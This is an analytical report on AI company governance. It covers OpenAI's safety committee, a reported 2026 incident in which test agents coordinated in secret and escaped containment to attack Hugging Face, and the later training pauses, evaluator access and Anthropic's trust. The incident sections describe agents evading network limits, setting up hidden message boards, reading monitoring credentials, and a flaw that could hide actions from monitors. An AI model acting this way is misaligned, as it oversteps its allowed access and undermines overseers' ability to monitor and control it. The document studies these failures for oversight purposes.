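OpenAI does not seem to have answered the coalition point by point, but it soon dealt with one of the complaints. On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He is now one of two directors, out of the Foundation's 11, who do not sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes the appointment for coming only about six weeks before the deadline but accepts that it met the requirement. California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, which on a strict reading might mean someone already on the board in October 2025 and so exclude Christiano. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the same commitment without that word.

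Christiano is an unusual choice for a company that wants a safety committee to raise few objections. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they could verify from outside. The other nine directors can outvote him and Kolter on the full board, but his expertise should count for more on the committee, especially if the committee really has no staff.

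California's attorney general was by then investigating the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company and the Foundation, alleging that OpenAI had tested models without adequate safeguards even though it knew they were dangerous.

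The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of refusing to give the state detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of. OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says the company otherwise responded to its subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The complaint also cites Christiano's sentence about loss of control as evidence of the danger, attributing it to "current and former employees".

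OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem and had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. OpenAI had also assigned the SSC to oversee the company's own investigation of the attack. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would begin assessing its models and safeguards.

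The court has not yet tested the allegations. The 2025 memorandum already required regular meetings and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but Bonta still felt he needed subpoenas. The front page of his complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses generally, so he could have brought those claims without the memorandum. He also sued the Foundation along with the company, which suggests that he doesn't regard the Foundation as an independent overseer that the company let down.

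### The annual report

The first annual report should show how the Foundation has used its powers. The memorandum sets no date for it, but the first year after the restructuring ended in late October 2026. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not yet published one, and there was still no sign of it in early December. OpenAI appears to be late, unless it released the report very quietly.

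The memorandum also specifies little about the report beyond requiring it to be "fully public" and to demonstrate progress towards the mission. OpenAI could probably satisfy that with an account of its popular products and the Foundation's grants. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) observes that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, so it is hard to think of an activity that none of them could describe in those terms. The coalition wants more concrete information and has asked OpenAI to say when and how the SSC required safeguards or delays, when the committee learned of incidents, and how much money and staff it has.

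### What a share listing would change

AP (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share listing in June 2026. The company now plans to go public in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*.

On paper, the Foundation could keep its control. As long as it holds the Class N shares, even a bidder who bought every ordinary share could not appoint directors. This prevents the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales describe in their theory of amoral drift.

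The main legal risk is that the Foundation agrees to give up its rights. The California Department of Justice accepted that the Foundation's board could decide to give up the Class N shares. Nine of the board's 11 directors also govern the company, which might ask the Foundation to do so. The attorney general would get 21 days' notice of a change of control or of an amendment that weakened the shares. An ordinary sale of stock that did not affect these rights would not require notice.

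The SSC's approval right is easier to change because it rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum gives him no power to block the change. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights and the power over directors would remain after a listing. OpenAI does not appear to have done so publicly.

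Money may put more pressure on the committee than any change in the documents. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, and the November figure was nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The company has also committed to around $750 billion in computing by the end of the decade. Once the shares trade publicly, a delay to an important model could cut the company's value by billions of dollars within hours. That would reduce employees' savings and the value of the Foundation's shareholding, which helps to pay for its grants. The SSC's members must ignore all this when they make safety decisions, but they would be under more pressure than they are now.

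A listing would make it easier for outsiders to sue over OpenAI's duties as a public benefit corporation. At present a shareholder needs 2 per cent of the company to sue, which would cost about $25 billion at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. Delaware's lower threshold of $2 million in shares applies only to listed companies, so after a listing a charity or pension fund with that holding could bring a case.

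## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May, but the tests were still running when the attack began. Over the next few months, OpenAI paused training twice and held back a model it had planned to release.

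The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, and it had switched some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

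### What staff knew, and when

On 26 August, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each published a report. METR's team included a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The table is based on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which gives the fuller account of what the staff did.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew | What they decided |
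|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left one another notes on an improvised message board and reached the internet against the rules | An internal team | The work continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call response staff | They advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed a server, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders, whose leaders did not know about the message board | They took the server offline, closed the known flaw and rebuilt it |
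| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Unclear | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access, set up a new message board and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff | They investigated and began stopping the tests |
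| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Security staff, then executives | They informed Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym across the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack | The public | |

The accounts mostly agree on dates, and the discrepancies don't change the order of events. METR's transcripts also place the new message board on 8 July and the start of the attack on 11 July. METR gives both 7 and 8 July for the launch of the tests. OpenAI's summary lists the rebuilt server under 8 July, but its technical report has the server running on 6 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does.

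A bigger weakness is that OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew and decided. It set the period METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and METR reviewed almost nothing from before 7 July. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope of METR's review. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though METR wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. What OpenAI disclosed is damaging enough to the company to be credible, but outsiders cannot tell what is missing.

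### Who could have stopped the tests

The on-call staff on 27 June probably had the best chance to prevent the attack. They knew which test was causing the trouble and that its agents were using a message board to get around the network. Their reasons for letting it run are not public. A hacking test is bound to set off security alarms, so they may have thought this alarm was a normal result of the test.

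By 5 July the evidence was much more serious, and the responders had authority to act, since they shut down the affected server. But the leaders of the response still did not know about the message board, which one team had seen in May and the on-call staff had identified eight days earlier. Rebuilding the server wiped the board as a side effect. The leaders seem to have treated the matter as a software fault, which they repaired and reported to the software's maker.

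The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse than the advice of 27 June. The tests had already stopped, so nobody had to interrupt them, and OpenAI knew that someone had taken administrator control of a server. It had closed the flaw that allowed this, but by its own account it did not yet understand what the message board and the agents' internet access meant for containing them. OpenAI could have kept the tests stopped until it had investigated further, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

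OpenAI accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. It promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were vague. Under the new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default from June, when the tests continued unless somebody made a case for stopping them.

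OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded version. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident. An alert's usefulness also depends on how people respond to it, and the staff had already received one on 27 June.

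The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent that could tamper with that tool might have hidden everything else it did. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same thing.

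The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) very probably did not know about the message board in time, given that the leaders of the incident response did not. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July that the committee was overseeing the company's review. The technical report describes the committee's general role but no decision it made. The committee could not use any powers it has over development to respond while the warnings stayed with the staff who had seen them.

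### The August pause

OpenAI began with emergency measures. On 20 July it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That pause had apparently ended by then, but OpenAI was still holding its largest planned run while it used smaller experiments to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It restarted the largest run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

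OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It has not always given these reasons the same weight. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters on the day of the announcement that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September it presented the pause as its response to the incident and as proof that it would stop work it could not make safe. Both statements can be true, since the first was about the safeguards and the second about the pause, but the first made the changes look more voluntary.

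OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work and described "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave few figures. Its new monitoring also needed extra computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Anthropic had argued days earlier that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI therefore had no assurance that its closest rival would wait.

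OpenAI wrote that "we" had paused, without saying who decided. Under its Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had chosen would normally make that decision. The SSC might have asked for the pause, but OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced the pause or explained the restart.

### A threshold without safeguards

Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities in the model. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it would slow Astra's development. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

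By 1 September, OpenAI was sure enough to designate Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

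The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not list those safeguards. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year but had not changed the text for 17 months. In the coalition's view, OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards "at the moment of need".

It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. Throughout August, it allowed some training and testing of Astra under its strictest controls while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. It had also restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it formally designated the model. In the post announcing the designation, OpenAI also said that Astra's safeguards were already sufficient for release. On a lenient reading of the promise, OpenAI had specified the safeguards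 by then and had nothing left to halt. On a stricter reading, it had to halt once it could no longer rule out the Critical level, so a partial slowdown was not enough.

Without the list, OpenAI's leadership had to both write the standard and judge whether the company had met it, within a few weeks and with a valuable model on hold. If the 2025 framework had specified, for example, that a Critical model may be trained only without internet access, an employee or the SSC could have pointed to that rule and asked whether OpenAI was following it. Without such a rule, anyone who objected would have had to persuade the leadership that its new standard was too low.

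A provisional list would have been better than none, and OpenAI had time to write one after February 2026, when it first released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. In OpenAI's defence, nobody could have written a complete list in April 2025, and one written then would probably have missed the danger of agents leaving notes for one another. The duty to halt also seems to have had some effect even without a list, since Axios gave the framework as the reason for slowing Astra's development.

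In May 2026, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties under the California law if it breaks this framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches Critical, so that commitment appears only in the earlier document, which OpenAI is freer to ignore.

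### September, and the model OpenAI held back

In September, a research model in training got past the August safeguards by using a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to stop the tests.

This time OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it must have begun around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which may be a misprint for 20 September. If 2 September is correct, OpenAI waited more than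 two weeks before pausing.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration. The company fixed these and barred frontier training from all access to the live internet. It then reported finding no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This is a modest claim because it covers only easy routes, and the agents in July had put a lot of effort into finding difficult ones.

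OpenAI told the public about the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood had published weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

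During the September pause, news also came out that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Four weeks earlier OpenAI had called the original Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because it was much better at respecting such limits. Releasing a newer version that did worse at this would have been awkward as well as dangerous.

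OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back, giving up a release in a very competitive market. It is not publicly known whether the SSC asked for the delay. OpenAI wrote that its judgments at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC, which is weaker wording than one would expect for a committee with an approval right.

### Would OpenAI have paused unobserved?

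The warnings of May, June and early July support the case for outside pressure, because none of them led to more than a short interruption. OpenAI slowed its research substantially only once the attack was public. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

OpenAI's record on disclosure also suggests that it told the public only what it had to. At the Black Hat conference, after the organisers invited it to speak, OpenAI revealed that the trouble went back to May, Fortune reported. Another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki site and used it as a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

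OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July because of its own alert, before it had connected them to Hugging Face, so pressure cannot explain the first shutdown. It then found Hugging Face's credentials in the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. OpenAI would probably have discovered what its agents had done even if Hugging Face had never announced an attack, though it might not have told anyone else.

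OpenAI's responses to dangers that outsiders didn't know about are better evidence of self-restraint. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw it fail in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI also decided to slow Astra after seeing internal results that it could have kept to itself for a while, although announcing them also advertised how capable the model was.

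The September pause is probably a mixture of the two. On 27 June, OpenAI did not stop even a single test when agents moved through its network, but less than three months later it paused reinforcement learning on all its frontier models after one brief escape. By then it had better monitors and stricter rules, but it had also faced several investigations and a great deal of bad publicity. Its staff had also seen what could happen if they let such a run continue, and that may have mattered more than any of these.

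All the training pauses were short, and as far as is publicly known, OpenAI alone decided when to end them. Waiting 11 days is very different from waiting a year while rivals release better models. If OpenAI's leaders had wanted to restart on 22 September with the flaws still unfixed, only the SSC might have had the power to block them from inside the organisation, and someone would have had to tell it about the flaws.

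## Employees and outside evaluators as a check

Before the Hugging Face attack, some of OpenAI's employees knew about warning signs that its directors very probably did not. This is normal, because the people who run tests and read results see problems first. They are also hard to replace, at least until AI can do their work. Employees who object to a decision can refuse to carry it out, leave, or tell somebody who might stop it. OpenAI's staff had enormous power in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave, but a few worried safety researchers have much less.

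### What keeps employees quiet

If one researcher refuses a task, the company can usually give it to a colleague. Resigning is expensive because AI companies pay partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over several years. Anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested shares. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up unvested shares when he quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. The Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision, and lawmakers took notice, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But a resignation removes somebody who might have objected to the next risky decision.

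The Irish Times' *OpenAI creates committee to monitor safety of its artificial intelligence models* (2024) reports that OpenAI had a policy of cancelling former employees' equity if they spoke out against the company. OpenAI dropped the policy in May 2024. It said it had never taken back vested shares, even from people who refused to sign its exit papers, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). It also released former employees from promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, former employees could not have known that it wouldn't.

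Jan Leike, Sutskever's co-lead on OpenAI's work on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned the same month and wrote that his team had been "struggling" for computing resources. OpenAI dissolved the team and within weeks announced the first version of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), with Altman as a member. The timing suggests that the resignations had some effect, though the committee became a serious check only after the board gave it more authority that September.

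Employees who stay and complain risk dismissal. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the leak allegation was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds his claim credible.

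### What California law protects

Since January 2026, California's AI safety law, SB 53, has given more protection to employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An alignment researcher probably qualifies, but contractors do not, and neither does a salesperson who happens to hear about a risk.

These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer may not punish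 employees for making such a report or use a contract to forbid it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on their response to the person who made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter.

An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an injunction and recover legal fees if they win. The employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees a good deal, because a company can nearly always find some other fault in someone it wants to dismiss.

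SB 53 might not have helped much in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI employee who noticed in May that agents were leaving one another notes would have had to believe the notes pointed to a possible catastrophe for the law to help. About six weeks passed between the first notes and the attack on Hugging Face, so a quarterly report could easily have reached the directors too late. The law also doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist, post on social media or talk to an outside evaluator.

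### "Pacing the Frontier"

After the attack, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Jasmine Wang, the OpenAI researcher who coined this use of "pacing", said 1,386 people had signed, including herself, and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier developers.

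The letter asked the US government to act, so it put less pressure on the companies than the 2023 letter had put on OpenAI's board. Governments respond much more slowly than boards, and this time no rival was offering jobs to people who wanted everyone to slow down. But the companies' leaders did start using the phrase. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, titled his essay on the subject "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman publicly agreed.

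### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood team that examined it.

OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They referred to a further breach of trust that the three had not mentioned publicly, but did not say what it was.

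Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI cited their dealings with evaluators when it dismissed them. Balesni wrote that in his exit call, OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real cause was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, and that she had once needed this access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

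The accounts are more compatible than they seem, because Korbak could have been doing his job and still have told METR something that OpenAI's rules required him to keep secret. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, and OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to discuss former employees in public. But OpenAI could have told Korbak privately which conversation it objected to. By his account it didn't, so his former colleagues can't tell what they may safely say to an evaluator either.

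SB 53 probably would not protect anything Balesni or Korbak told METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Korbak's internal warnings might be protected if he gave them to a manager and could show that he reasonably feared a catastrophe. If he also showed that the warnings had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its case in court.

In a letter to the SSC and other OpenAI bodies, the three asked the company not to use their dismissal as a pretext for dropping outside evaluators. They also asked it to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to set out clearly how employees may work with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, so the dismissed employees' worst fears about METR did not come true. But the new terms limit which employees the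 evaluators can talk to.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Developers had long let outsiders test some models before release. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that this lets the evaluator watch a model during training, follow decisions about it and question employees. Pre-release tests could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage.

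In his September essay, Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and on the same day Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

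OpenAI's agreements are much narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
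- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four outside evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so an employee who hasn't been approved cannot report something damaging to Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

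OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, since six weeks with a handful of models is useful but not employee-like.

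### Who pays

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on evaluators' independence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that an evaluator should have no other significant business with a frontier developer and accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears not to meet the first condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies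 have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose business if its report frightened Anthropic's customers, even if its evaluation fee stayed the same.

In Anthropic's defence, it needs many qualified people quickly, and a large consultancy can hire them faster than a nonprofit can. It also signed up other evaluators. But its later statement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. If shares would compromise an evaluator, a joint sales business probably would too.

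METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides its equipment. Goodfire looks less independent. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz compares its assessment to contract work. He also notes that Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which it probably would not have done if it mainly wanted to please OpenAI.

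### Who decides what gets published

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can remove narrowly defined categories of information, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

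Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, although the key only worked for public models. But the same information may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger.

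Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix any problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is standard practice for security flaws and reasonable here if it is short.

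The most worrying restriction is in Transluce's agreement, which bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will study at least one such model. If it finds that the model is as dangerous as the one behind the Hugging Face attack, the public won't learn this from its report.

Developers also choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant the team's requests for further access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI could end the relationship just by letting the pilot run out. Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. But banks don't choose their examiners, who work for an authority that can give the banks orders.

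### A few people and a great deal of material

If Wang's estimate is right, the frontier developers together employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people. METR has six people at Anthropic. Accenture's planned investment comes to about $200 million a year, far more than a typical nonprofit could spend, but OpenAI alone takes in that much in about a day and a half.

In the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. More money would help, but evaluators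 with a few days and thousands of transcripts also need employees willing to tell them which transcripts to read.

### What evaluators can do without a veto

None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release, but they can make it harder for a company to rely on a bad argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report. Anthropic could have ignored the review, but anyone could then have compared the review with the report.

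Evaluators also inform people who do have power over the companies. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack. In November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, the report prompted calls for new regulation. Anthropic had given METR the access it needed for this work, and must have known that the findings might be unwelcome.

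The SSC may be the most useful reader of the evaluators' findings inside OpenAI, because it otherwise depends heavily on management for information. Transluce will send the committee its complete, unredacted findings, including those on internal models, and can raise concerns with it directly if talks with OpenAI's executives fail. If Transluce finds a serious flaw in OpenAI's tests, the committee will at least know about it and could refuse to approve the next model until OpenAI fixes it.

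## Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic's internal evaluators can criticise a decision but cannot reverse it. Some of the power to replace the people who made it lies with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* The prospectus for that sale describes the trust's powers and a new share that gives seven founders a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters.

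### What the founders designed

Anthropic's founders wrote a first version of the trust into their investment documents in 2021 and finished the design in 2023. Anthropic argued that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and conditions, but the public has no contract with an AI developer and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is allowed to consider the public's interests, but its directors do not answer to the public. The founders therefore created the trust as an unusual kind of shareholder that would hold the directors to the company's mission, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

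The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which has almost no financial value but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic thought that a young company works best with simple governance and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. Starting slowly also left time to correct mistakes.

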